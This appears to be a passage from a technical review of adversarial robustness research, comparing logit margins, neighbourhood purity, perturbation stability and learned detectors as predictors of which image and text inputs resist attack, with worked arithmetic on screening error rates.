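In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) find a similar dependence on homophily when the attacker corrupts the training data instead of an input at test time. They divide the training labels or the links into separate parts, train one network on each part, and have the networks vote on every node. One corrupted label or one added or removed link affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Apart from ties, the prediction stays the same as long as the number of corruptions is no more than half the top class's lead over the runner-up. If 70 of 100 networks choose one topic and 20 choose another, 25 corruptions cannot change the result.

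The certificate is again a class margin divided by the most that one change can reduce it, which is 2 here because a single network can switch its vote from the top class to the runner-up. But with 281 parts and 40% of Cora-ML's nodes used for training, each network gets only about four labels for seven topics. Gosch and colleagues therefore give each network extra labels, partly by spreading the known ones along the links, and add artificial links where the real ones are too sparse.

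Spreading labels along links works well only if linked nodes usually share a class. On artificial graphs, the certificates began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and they became strong above 70%. On Cora, 81% of links do so. These percentages describe whole graphs, so they don't show which nodes resist attack. The mechanism also differs from the one in the averaging example. Agreement between neighbours helps the networks learn from very few labels, and better-trained networks agree more often in the final vote.

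## How well the class margin ranks examples by robustness

Theory does not establish how evenly the logit margin shrinks around different inputs, so only measurement can show how well the margin ranks those inputs by robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues compared rankings by logit margin with rankings by input margin on 47 robustly trained models.

They call a model margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

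d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂),

where d is the input margin and m is the logit margin. Only the order matters, so the scale of the logits makes no difference.

### When one threshold separates robust from vulnerable inputs

Computing a logit margin takes one pass through the network, while estimating an input margin takes many steps of an attack. It would therefore be convenient to treat every input with a logit margin of at most some threshold λ as vulnerable. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε, there is a λ that separates the inputs with an input margin of at most ε from the rest without errors.

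The proof works with any finite set of inputs. For the first half, let x be the input with the largest input margin among those whose input margin is at most ε, and let λ be its logit margin. Any other input has an input margin no larger than that of x exactly when its logit margin is no larger than λ, so the threshold λ selects the same inputs as the budget ε.

Conversely, if the two margins rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, no threshold is correct at every budget. The earlier photographs, for example, have logit margins of 2 and 1, and their labels flip at distances of 0.2 and 0.5. At a budget of 0.3, only the first is vulnerable. A threshold must be at least 2 to flag it, but would then also flag the second, so no threshold is correct at this budget.

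The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition, because two rankings agree when every cut in one matches a cut in the other. But it does show that whether a misordered pair causes an error depends on the budget. Both photographs are robust at a budget of 0.1 and vulnerable at 0.6, so their wrong order causes no error at either budget. A model can depart noticeably from margin consistency and still separate inputs well at one budget, if both inputs in most misordered pairs lie on the same side of that budget.

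### How closely the rankings agree

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input margins with FAB, a minimum-norm attack, without limiting the perturbation size. They used all 10,000 test images for the CIFAR models. Both margins refer to the class the model predicts, so the comparison includes misclassified images, and "robust" here means only that the predicted label does not change within the perturbation budget.

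They measured the agreement in three ways. Kendall's τ compares the two rankings over all pairs of images:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the two margins put 87.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for a τ of 0, the level expected from random rankings.

For a given perturbation budget, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

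The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of robust images that a screening rule flags when λ is high enough for the rule to flag 95% of the vulnerable images.

| Models | Budget | Kendall's τ | AUROC (%) | Robust images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 93–98 | 13–33 |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 94–98 | 12–30 |
| 10 on CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 96–99 | 6–22 |
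| 5 on ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 91–96 | 25–36 |
| XU80, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.43 | 83 | 83 |
| DI0, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.28 | 67 | 83 |

On all but two models, the logit margin ranks images well, but even a τ of 0.85 leaves about one pair in 13 in the wrong order. The AUROC is higher than one might expect from τ because two images in the wrong order often have similar input margins, so they usually fall on the same side of the budget. The logit margin also separated robust from vulnerable images well at other budgets. Below 2/255 and above 16/255, one of the two groups becomes too small for a balanced test.

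A more robust model isn't necessarily more margin-consistent. One CIFAR-100 model had a robust accuracy of 18.95% and a τ of 0.83, while XU80 had a robust accuracy of 63.89% and a τ of 0.43.

All these figures depend on how well FAB finds the nearest boundary. FAB uses differences between logits, so it largely avoids the false link between confidence and robustness that can appear when an attack uses cross-entropy. FAB's distances also closely match robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is reassuring, but this comparison checks only how many images lie beyond 8/255. FAB could still overestimate the distances of images well beyond that budget, which could affect τ.

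Ngnawé and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the exact feature-space distance, which does not assume that the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart. This changed τ by at most 0.04. On one CIFAR-10 model it reduced false positives from 31% to 26%, but on most models the change was smaller.

On a strongly margin-consistent model, the logit margin also correlated strongly with robustness within each CIFAR-10 class, and it indicated which classes were less robust than others. On a weakly consistent model, the correlation differed considerably between classes.

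Ngnawé and colleagues also use the logit margin to estimate robust accuracy. They attack a small random sample, find the margin threshold that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy, and count the correctly classified test images above that threshold. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points for most models. But simply counting how many of 300 random images withstand the attack would give an average error of about 2.3 points when robust accuracy is near 50%, so the logit margin adds little to this estimate and is more useful for identifying which individual images are robust.

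### What the false positives mean for screening

Suppose someone screens 1,000 inputs, half of them vulnerable, with a threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable ones. At a false-positive rate of 13%, the screen flags 475 vulnerable inputs and 65 robust ones. It passes 435 robust inputs and 25 vulnerable ones, so about 95% of the inputs it passes are robust. At a false-positive rate of 30%, it flags 150 robust inputs and passes 350, along with 25 vulnerable ones, so about 93% of the inputs it passes are robust.

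A higher false-positive rate therefore mainly adds work. If a person or a slower check examines every flagged input, the number to examine rises from 540 to 625. With the 83% rate of DI0 and XU80, it rises to 890, and the screen is hardly worth using.

When vulnerable inputs are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If only 50 of the 1,000 inputs are vulnerable, false-positive rates of 13% and 30% produce about 124 and 285 false alarms, compared with 47 or 48 correct flags. Only 28% and 14% of the flagged inputs, respectively, are then vulnerable.

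The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison with neighbourhood purity. In the earlier illustration based on the ASK attack, full agreement among 50 neighbours raised the chance of resistance from 37% to 69%. In the study by Ngnawé and colleagues, a model with standard adversarial training had a false-positive rate of 23%. If 37% of images were again robust, 90% of those above the model's threshold would be robust. This suggests that the logit margin is the better indicator, but the two studies used different classifiers, attacks and definitions of success, and neither compared the indicators on the same images.

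The threshold has to be set separately for each model. The value needed to catch 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 ranged from 1.20 on one model to 11.04 on another. Using the screen on a model therefore requires first attacking a sample of inputs on that model.

An input that passes the screen is not certified as robust, and its predicted label may still be wrong. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a vulnerable input can lie on either side of the decision boundary, so the screen cannot detect classification mistakes. For example, a photograph of a dog that the model confidently classifies as a cat may pass.

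### Where the ranking breaks down

The two exceptions, DI0 and XU80, both come from training methods that directly enlarge input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues do not link these methods to the weak correlations. They attribute DI0 to Wu and colleagues in their main results table, but to Ding and colleagues, whose name fits the label, in the text and a later table.

Two models are too few to attribute the exceptions to their training methods. A related model, DI02, which was trained for ℓ2 robustness, had the lowest correlation of the ten ℓ2 models (τ = 0.66), but the logit margin still separated its robust and vulnerable images well (AUROC = 96%). Unequal distances between the weight vectors do not explain the exceptions, since using the exact feature-space distance raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80.

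XU80 also shows why AUROC alone can mislead. Its AUROC is a respectable 83%, but catching 95% of its vulnerable images means also flagging 83% of the robust ones. Some vulnerable images must therefore have logit margins as large as those of most robust images.

The features of these models contain more information about robustness than the logit margin does. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network, with five layers of 512 neurons, to predict an image's input margin from its features, and they call its output a pseudo-margin. They used 5,000 training images with estimated input margins and held back 1,000 of them for validation.

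| Model and score | Kendall's τ | AUROC (%) | Robust images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI0, logit margin | 0.28 | 67 | 83 |
| DI0, pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88 | 51 |
| XU80, logit margin | 0.43 | 83 | 83 |
| XU80, pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 94 | 33 |

Although the improvement is large, the pseudo-margin still ranks images worse than the plain logit margin does on the other CIFAR-10 models. It also requires attacking thousands of images, but only once per model.

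The even stretching of distances that Ngnawé and colleagues suggest as the reason for margin consistency is known as a local isometry up to scale. If x′ is the nearest point to x with a different label, it means that

‖x − x′‖ = κ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

with the same κ for every input. The order of the images would then carry over from pixels to features, and from features to logit margins.

They tested the two steps of this argument separately on the CIFAR-10 models. For all the models except XU80 and DI0, the correlation between distance in pixels and distance in features was 0.66 to 0.83, and the correlation between distance in features and the logit margin was 0.69 to 0.82. The two correlations were 0.49 and 0.64 for XU80, and 0.57 and 0.46 for DI0. XU80 therefore loses more of the order in the first step, and DI0 loses more in the second. The correlations fit the hypothesis but don't prove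 it, because the stretch could vary from image to image and still preserve much of the order.

Very long training might weaken margin consistency. When training continues after a network has fitted its training data perfectly, the features of each class tend to gather at the class mean, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, every cat image would have the same features and the same logit margin, however far it was from the boundary in pixels. Neighbourhood purity could not rank the examples either, because every image would have neighbours of one class only.

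In practice the collapse is incomplete. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the remaining differences between an image's features and its class mean contain the information about its distance from the boundary. They did not measure how τ changes as training continues, so the warning is untested.

### Correcting the margin for the slope

Another way to improve the ranking is to estimate how quickly each image's logit margin can fall. To choose which training images to mislabel in their audit, Jung and Szyller used the score

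m(x) − ε ‖∇m(x)‖₁,

which estimates the smallest logit margin that an ℓ∞ attacker can reach within the budget, if the slope stays the same over that distance. The calculation requires one gradient in addition to the ordinary prediction.

The photographs' logit margins of 2 and 1 fall at rates of 10 and 2. At a budget of 0.15, their scores are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the photograph with the smaller logit margin now ranks as more robust.

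Jung and Szyller compared this score with the plain logit margin on a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The trained model assigned the false label to 98% of the mislabelled images with the lowest corrected scores, compared with 23% of those with the lowest logit margins and 23% of those chosen at random.

However, an image that learns a false label is not necessarily easy to attack. Among the images that had learned the false label, an attack restored the true label for 64% of those chosen by the corrected score and 63% of those chosen by the logit margin. The experiment shows that the correction selects different images, but not that it ranks ordinary images better by robustness.

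### ImageNet and classifiers based on similarity

The results on ImageNet are similar to those on the smaller datasets, but they come from only five models and 1,000 images. The four convolutional networks had correlations of 0.73 to 0.78. The fifth model, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had the lowest correlation, 0.63, and was the most robust. Three other transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, had correlations of 0.71 to 0.81, so a low correlation does not seem to be typical of transformers.

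Some newer models classify by similarity instead of using a trained last layer. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns an image and a list of class names into vectors and picks the name whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Its logits are these similarities multiplied by a constant, so ranking images by logit margin or by similarity gap gives the same order.

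The unequal distances between classes could matter more for CLIP than for the models above. If class-name vectors have length 1, two names with a cosine similarity of 0.9, perhaps two dog breeds, lie about 0.45 apart, while names with a similarity of 0.5 lie 1 apart. The formula for linear classifiers then puts an image with a similarity gap of 0.05 about 0.11 from the boundary with the similar class but only 0.05 from the boundary with the dissimilar one. The same gap can therefore represent different distances, even without the network's uneven stretching of pixel changes. How well the gap ranks images by input margin on such models remains to be measured.

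Similarity gaps can also describe robustness to non-adversarial disturbances. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) examined models that turn microscope images of tissue into feature vectors. These vectors encode the tissue's biology, but also confounders such as which medical centre prepared and scanned it. A classifier that learns to recognise the centre may fail on images from other centres.

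For each image, they compare the average distances to two sets of neighbours: the five nearest with the same biology but from another centre, and the five nearest from the same centre but with different biology. Their margin is positive if the neighbours with the same biology are closer on average. On 20,400 images of lymph-node tissue, the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across 20 models, and the share of images with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9% to 99%.

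These margins can show differences between models that labels alone do not. Two of the models identified tumour tissue with a balanced accuracy of 97% by a vote among neighbours, but their median margins were 0.20 and −0.44. An earlier index, which counts labels in a neighbourhood of fixed size, ranked the models in nearly the same order. However, it does not score individual images, and for every model, fewer than half of the images in this dataset contributed to it.

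Even the models with the best medians had some images whose nearest neighbours came from the same centre but had a different diagnosis. Grisi and colleagues did not attack any images, so a positive margin indicates resistance to differences between centres, not to adversarial perturbations.

### Models without adversarial training

Almost all the evidence for margin consistency comes from models trained to resist attack. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that input margins may mean little on undefended models. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies margin consistency to microscope slides, also describes input margins on undefended models as lacking interpretive value.

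A large logit margin on an ordinary network is also a poor predictor of how confidently a robust network classifies the same image. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with and without adversarial training. The robust networks resisted attacks better but had smaller logit margins on average. The two kinds of network also differed significantly in which images they classified confidently. Robust networks tended to be confident about images with plain backgrounds, while ordinary ones were confident about a more diverse set.

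The logit margin is less useful on ordinary networks because of their local slope. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes a detector that uses an estimate of this slope to reject any input whose logit margin is small enough for an attacker to have produced it within the budget. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. On an adversarially trained network, it rejected 32.2% of them and still caught at least 99% of successful attacks.

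The method detects images that someone has already attacked, which is a different task from finding clean images that are vulnerable to attack. But both tasks depend on the size of the logit margin relative to the change an attacker can cause. Adversarial training and a smaller attack budget both improve that ratio. On a vision transformer with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the method caught all the attacks tested while rejecting 3.6% of clean images.

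### Whether stability under mild changes adds anything

A direct way to test an input is to change it slightly and see whether the label stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examined whether this gives more information than the model's confidence on the original image. They used six mild changes:

- rotating the image by 2°
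- raising its brightness by 10%
- raising its contrast by 10%
- adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1
- blurring it slightly
- compressing it as a JPEG at quality 75

None of these changes is an attack. The main tests ran seven networks three times on each of four datasets, for a total of 84 runs. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and Kalita and Singh trained only a new last layer for each dataset.

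The images were divided into ten groups by logit margin. Within these groups, how far the logits moved under the changes was, on average, barely better than guessing at separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones (AUROC 0.515). Adding logit movement and label stability to a prediction based on the logit margin raised the AUROC by only 0.003.

This figure is for detecting misclassified images. It doesn't show whether stability would help to identify images that resist an attack, since a label can be stable or fragile whether or not it is correct.

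If a change moves the logits by a vector Δ and flips the label, the original logit margin was at most √2 ‖Δ‖₂. A flip therefore requires a small margin, a large movement, or both. On the study's convolutional networks, the size of the movement had almost no correlation with the logit margin (−0.02). The images that flipped under these six changes mostly had small margins, so the logit margin alone identified most of the fragile images.

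Kalita and Singh use the inequality to derive a guarantee that needs no Lipschitz constant. They apply the six changes to 1,000 calibration images, multiply each image's largest movement by √2, and choose a threshold that only about 5% of these values exceed. They then accept a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold. The probability that an image is accepted and flips under any of the six changes is at most 5%.

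In the experiments it was 0.02% on average and at most 0.3% in any run. The method accepted 23.2% of images overall, but the share varied from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images and undergo only the same six changes, and an attacker can break both assumptions.

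The type of change may also affect how useful the class margin is. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) studies predictions from tabular data, such as credit records, when parts of the evidence are missing. The class margin and other ordinary confidence scores were poor at identifying the predictions that failed. Removing a whole piece of evidence can change an input much more than a slight blur does, and the effect depends on how heavily the prediction relies on that piece.

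### Inputs crafted to show a large margin

In principle, a perfect ranking by logit margin would also detect attacked images. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a cat by at most ε so that the model classifies it as a dog. The attacked image is within ε of the original, which has a different label, so its own input margin is at most ε. If margin consistency also held for attacked images, the logit-margin threshold for ε would flag every successful attack.

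Ngnawé and colleagues found that, on each model, 99% of the adversarial images produced by FAB had logit margins well below the threshold for catching vulnerable images. On the model with standard adversarial training, for instance, 99% had margins of at most 0.06, while the threshold was 11.04. But FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation, so it stops just across the boundary, where the top two logits are nearly tied. Ngnawé and colleagues leave the study of images crafted to have a large margin for future research.

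An attacker who reaches the boundary with budget left can continue past it. Kalita and Singh ran PGD, which keeps raising the loss, on 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and compared the top-class probability of clean and attacked images. An AUROC of 1 would mean that every clean image had a higher top-class probability than every attacked one. The AUROC was 0.37 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, a random attacked image therefore had a higher top-class probability than a random clean one about 98% of the time.

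Similarity gaps have the same weakness. *CLIPure* (2025) reports examples from CLIP in which attacked images had abnormally high cosine similarity to the top-ranked wrong classes, while the similarities of clean images were more even. Ordinary CLIP models have no adversarial training, so these results don't show how large a margin an attacker could create on a robust model. A robust model's scores change more slowly with the input, which should limit that margin, but the correlations on clean test images cannot rule out exceptions that an attacker might search for.

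Stability under mild changes adds information in this situation. Kalita and Singh combined the stability of the label and of the top-class probability into one score, which separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. The distance an image's features moved under the six changes separated them better, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.94 at the three budgets.

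An attacker who knew about the stability score could evade it, but fewer of the attacks would change the label. Kalita and Singh designed an attack that raises the loss while keeping the new label stable under the six changes. With a heavy weight on stability at 4/255, the score's AUROC fell to 0.09, because the attacked images had become more stable than clean ones. Only 6% of these attacks changed the label, compared with 98% when stability was given no weight. With a lighter weight, 70% changed the label and the AUROC was 0.67. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger versions of the attack, which might more often change the label and evade the score together.

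## Predicting resistant inputs for unseen models and attacks

If a photograph resists attack because of something in the photograph itself, it should still resist when the network or the attack changes. Raina and Gales tested this on images and then on text. Different attacks ranked the images in nearly the same order, but their rankings of the text inputs hardly matched.

### Inputs that are robust on every network

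*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* sorts images with two thresholds. An image is attackable for a model if the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer is below the lower threshold, robust if that perturbation is above the higher one, and neither if it falls in between. An image is universally robust if it is robust on every model in a set, so adding a model can shrink this group but never enlarge it.

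Raina and Gales used four networks of different designs, with ordinary training, for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured perturbation sizes with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues that moves every colour value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. They classed an image as attackable if an amount below 0.05 changed its label, and as robust if the amount had to exceed 0.39.

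If colour values run from 0 to 1, 0.39 is about 99/255, or twelve times the usual budget. Few images are likely to have a true input margin that large on an ordinary network, so many of those that pass the threshold probably pass only because FGSM is a weak attack.

### A detector trained on three networks

Attacking every image on every network takes a lot of computation, so Raina and Gales trained small detectors to predict the outcome. For each of three networks (VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet), a detector with one hidden layer takes the network's features for an image and outputs the probability that the image is robust on that network. They trained the detectors on 10,000 images that weren't used to train the networks.

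For a new image, Raina and Gales average the three probabilities and raise the result to a power of at least 1, because an image is less likely to be robust on many networks than on one. The power lowers every probability but doesn't change how the images rank.

They then took a fourth network, a WideResNet, as the target and tried to find the robust images among the 10,000 test images. The detector uses nothing from the target. They compared the detector with the target's softmax confidence (the probability of its top class) and with the average confidence of the other three networks.

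The F1 score combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are robust, and recall is the share of robust images that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Each figure below is calculated at the threshold that gives the best F1. For the PGD rows, Raina and Gales measured robustness with an eight-step PGD attack and lowered the threshold for "robust" to 0.10, but they still trained the detectors only on FGSM.

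| Robust on | Attack | Dataset | Target's confidence | Other networks' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four networks | FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| All four networks | FGSM | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| All four networks | PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| All four networks | PGD | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.233 |
| The target | FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
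| The target | FGSM | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| The target | PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.195 | 0.291 | 0.146 |
| The target | PGD | CIFAR-100 | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.307 |

The detector identifies universally robust images far better than the target's confidence does. However, these images must be robust on all four networks, and the detector had learned from attacks on three of them, while the target's confidence concerns only the fourth. The rows for the target alone are a better test of prediction for an unseen model. There, the detector does better than confidence on CIFAR-100 and worse on CIFAR-10.

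Another CIFAR-10 result suggests that much of the resistance was specific to a network. When Raina and Gales looked only for images that were robust on the target but not on all three other networks, using the target's confidence scored 0.486, slightly below the 0.501 for finding every image robust on the target. Universally robust images were therefore probably a small share of those robust on the target.

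Vulnerable images were much easier to find. For CIFAR-100 images that FGSM could easily flip on all four networks, the target's confidence scored 0.792 and the detector scored 0.831.

### How rarity lowers the F1 score

The scores for universally robust images are low partly because such images are rare. Suppose a detector flags 60% of the robust images and 1% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 images are robust, it flags 60 of them along with 99 others, and its F1 is 0.46. If only 20 are robust, it flags 12 of them and about 100 others, and its F1 falls to 0.18, even though it separates the two groups equally well.

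The published F1 scores also put an upper limit on the number of robust images. A method that flags every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share π of images that are robust, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). Because Raina and Gales tried every threshold, no method could score less than this. On CIFAR-100, the target's confidence had an F1 of 0.026 under FGSM, so at most about 1.3% of the test images, or 130, were robust on all four networks. Under PGD its F1 was 0.005, so the limit is about 25 images. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the limit is about 40.

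The detector's fall from 0.565 to 0.233 on CIFAR-100 may therefore be due more to the rarity of robust images than to a failure to generalise to the new attack. With 20 robust images, a detector that flagged 40 images and was right about seven would score 0.233. That is far better than chance, but a difference of two or three images would change the score noticeably. The CIFAR-10 score of 0.048 is even weaker evidence. With 40 robust images, a detector would get that score if it flagged 85 images and was right about three.

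### How far attacks agree on images

Raina and Gales also ranked the images by perturbation size under different attacks on the same network. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the FGSM and PGD rankings ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. Raina and Gales also compared FGSM with four other attacks, including the Carlini–Wagner attack and one that changes only a few influential pixels. Across all these comparisons, the correlation was about 0.82 to 0.95.

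They take this to mean that changing the attack only requires new thresholds. That is reasonable for most images but less so for the rarest. If two sets of perturbation sizes follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, only a little over half of the top 1% in one set are also in the top 1% of the other. Even when the correlation over the whole dataset is high, the two sets can therefore differ considerably in which few images are the most robust.

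Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, directly measured how much the hardest images for two attacks overlap. They ranked street scenes by the number of steps each attack needed to make a pedestrian detector miss someone. The hardest fifth under one attack overlapped with the hardest fifth under the other by 71% on one dataset and 80% on a second, compared with the 20% expected from unrelated rankings. Strong agreement was to be expected because both attacks follow gradients on the same model with the same budget and step size.

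### Why attacks on text disagree

In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales repeated the experiment with film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and tweets, labelled with one of six emotions. The attacks replace words, and the size of a perturbation is the distance between numerical representations of the text before and after the replacement. The detectors used features from three language models, and the target was a fourth, ELECTRA.

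Results with the TextFooler attack resembled those for images. In identifying film reviews that were robust on all four models, the detector had an F1 of 0.302, against 0.165 for the target's confidence. But the rank correlation between TextFooler and a second attack, BAE, was only 0.03 to 0.17 on the models tested.

A detector trained on TextFooler was therefore no use for finding the reviews most vulnerable to BAE. The detector and both confidence scores each had an F1 of 0.555 on this task. Flagging every review would produce the same score if 38% of them were vulnerable on all four models, so probably none of the methods found anything useful.

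Raina and Gales tested four attacks on film reviews that a model had classified correctly. Each attack alone succeeded on 61% to 85% of the reviews, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%, so most reviews that resisted one attack were vulnerable to another.

Raina and Gales explain this by the changes that each attack permits. They define the size of the smallest successful change to a text x as

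min { G(x, x′) : x′ ∈ A(x) and F(x′) ≠ F(x) },

where F is the model's answer, G is the distance between the two texts, and A(x) is the set of rewrites that the attack permits. TextFooler chooses replacements from words with similar numerical representations, BAE asks a language model for words that fit the sentence, and a third attack, PWWS, uses a dictionary of synonyms. Suppose a model labels "a slow, thoughtful film" as positive, and changing "thoughtful" to "long" flips the label. A language model might suggest "long" for that position, but a synonym dictionary would not. The review would then be vulnerable to one attack and possibly resistant to the other.

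Image attacks with the same norm and budget all search the same set of changes and differ only in how well they search it, which would explain why they agree much more than the text attacks do. However, the text attacks also differ in their search methods and distance measures, which could also lower the correlation. Giving two text attacks the same list of permitted rewrites would show how much of their disagreement comes from using different lists.

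The disagreement is also only partial. On BERT, the four attacks failed on 19%, 36%, 22% and 19% of the reviews. If these failures were independent, only about 0.3% of reviews would resist all four, but 3.9% did. On the other three models, three to seven times as many reviews resisted all four attacks as independence would predict. A small group of reviews therefore seems harder to attack by any of these methods. The detector trained on TextFooler also had some success finding film reviews robust to BAE on all four models, with an F1 of 0.250 against 0.020 for the target's confidence.

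### Choosing the images to attack

If some inputs are much harder to attack than others, the choice of test images can affect how strong an attack looks. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, studied this with seven ordinary ImageNet networks, including two vision transformers, and the 19,025 validation images that all seven classified correctly. They attacked each image on one network and tested whether the perturbed image also fooled another, for all 42 ordered pairs of networks.

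They then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each. The success rate for a pair of networks differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the highest and lowest samples. Most of that difference is due to chance. At a success rate of 34%, samples of 1,000 have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the highest and lowest of 10,000 samples would typically be about 11 points apart. Two researchers who each drew one sample would usually see a much smaller difference.

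Counting successes for each image gives better evidence that some images are easier to attack than others. On average, an image's perturbations fooled the second network in about 14 of the 42 pairs. The count was below five for 585 images and above 25 for 1,743. Such counts would be very rare if every image were equally easy to attack and the outcomes were independent.

Ozbulak and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise these images with little computation. They divided the second-largest class probability by the largest, a ratio that is near 1 when the top two classes are almost tied. This ratio correlated at −0.64 with the ℓ2 size of the smallest PGD perturbation that fooled a second network, so images with nearly tied classes tended to need smaller perturbations.

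Success rates could differ greatly between images with low and high ratios. For PGD attacks computed on one of the transformers and tested on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, the success rate was 1.7% on the tenth of images with the lowest ratios and 88.2% on the tenth with the highest. With a stronger attack that accumulates gradients over its steps, the rates were 80.6% and 98.9%. Images that resist almost every attempt by one attack may therefore be easy targets for another, even if they are still harder to attack than other images. Ozbulak and colleagues found the ratio more reliable for identifying fragile images than hard ones, which fits the results of Raina and Gales.

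### When one network's perturbation fails on another

A perturbation that fools one network may fail on a second only because the second is vulnerable in a different direction, so the failure doesn't show that the image resists attack there. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) tested perturbations on copies of the same network trained from different random starting points. At small budgets, many perturbations that fooled the original network did not fool the copies.

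Training also affects how well perturbations transfer between models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared an ordinary and a robust version of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. PGD perturbations computed on the ordinary version succeeded on the robust one in 0.4% of cases, while transfer in the other direction succeeded in 5.6%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained models transfer better, including to models with a different architecture.

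These figures describe the perturbations. Testing whether the same images resist attack on two networks requires attacking each network separately and comparing the results image by image.

### Whether networks agree on which images are hard

In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked CIFAR-10 images by average loss over the whole of training. An image's position runs from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest, and the distance between two rankings is the average change in position. For unrelated rankings this distance would be one third, although Liu and colleagues give 0.375.

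The distance between ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34 was about 0.03, only slightly more than between two runs of the same network. The distance between training with FGSM and training with PGD was about 0.17. Liu and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends on the data and the type of perturbation, and hardly at all on the architecture.

The result for architectures may not concern attacked images, though. In that comparison, two runs of ResNet-18 differed by 0.0189. The comparison of attacks gives the same figure for clean images, while two runs with PGD differed by 0.0857. If the comparison of architectures used clean images, it shows only that the same images are hard for both networks to classify. Both networks are also variants of one basic design, and a high loss is not the same as a small input margin.

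Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared 16 adversarially trained models by which of 500 images survived AutoAttack. Kendall's τ between pairs of models ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, with a mean of 0.82. If half the images survive on each model, a τ of 0.82 means that two models agree on about 91% of images.

Much of this agreement remains without an attack. Ranking the images by their difficulty when clean gave a τ of 0.79, and Pan concludes that largely the same images are hard for all the models in general. The models all use the same basic architecture, ResNet-18, so the result shows agreement across training methods but doesn't test it across architectures. The ranking from one further model, whose robustness had collapsed during training, agreed much less with the others (τ = 0.39), so a badly trained model can evidently lose robustness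 on images that resist attack on other models.

### Why confidence looks useful in one study and useless in another

Raina and Gales conclude from their image experiments that uncertainty is "an inadequate proxy" for distance to the decision boundary. Yet Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit margin, which also measures how sure a model is, ranks images well by exactly that distance. The studies differ in several ways:

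| | Raina and Gales | Ozbulak and colleagues | Ngnawé and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ordinary | Ordinary | Adversarial |
| Score | Probability of the top class | Ratio of the top two probabilities | Logit margin |
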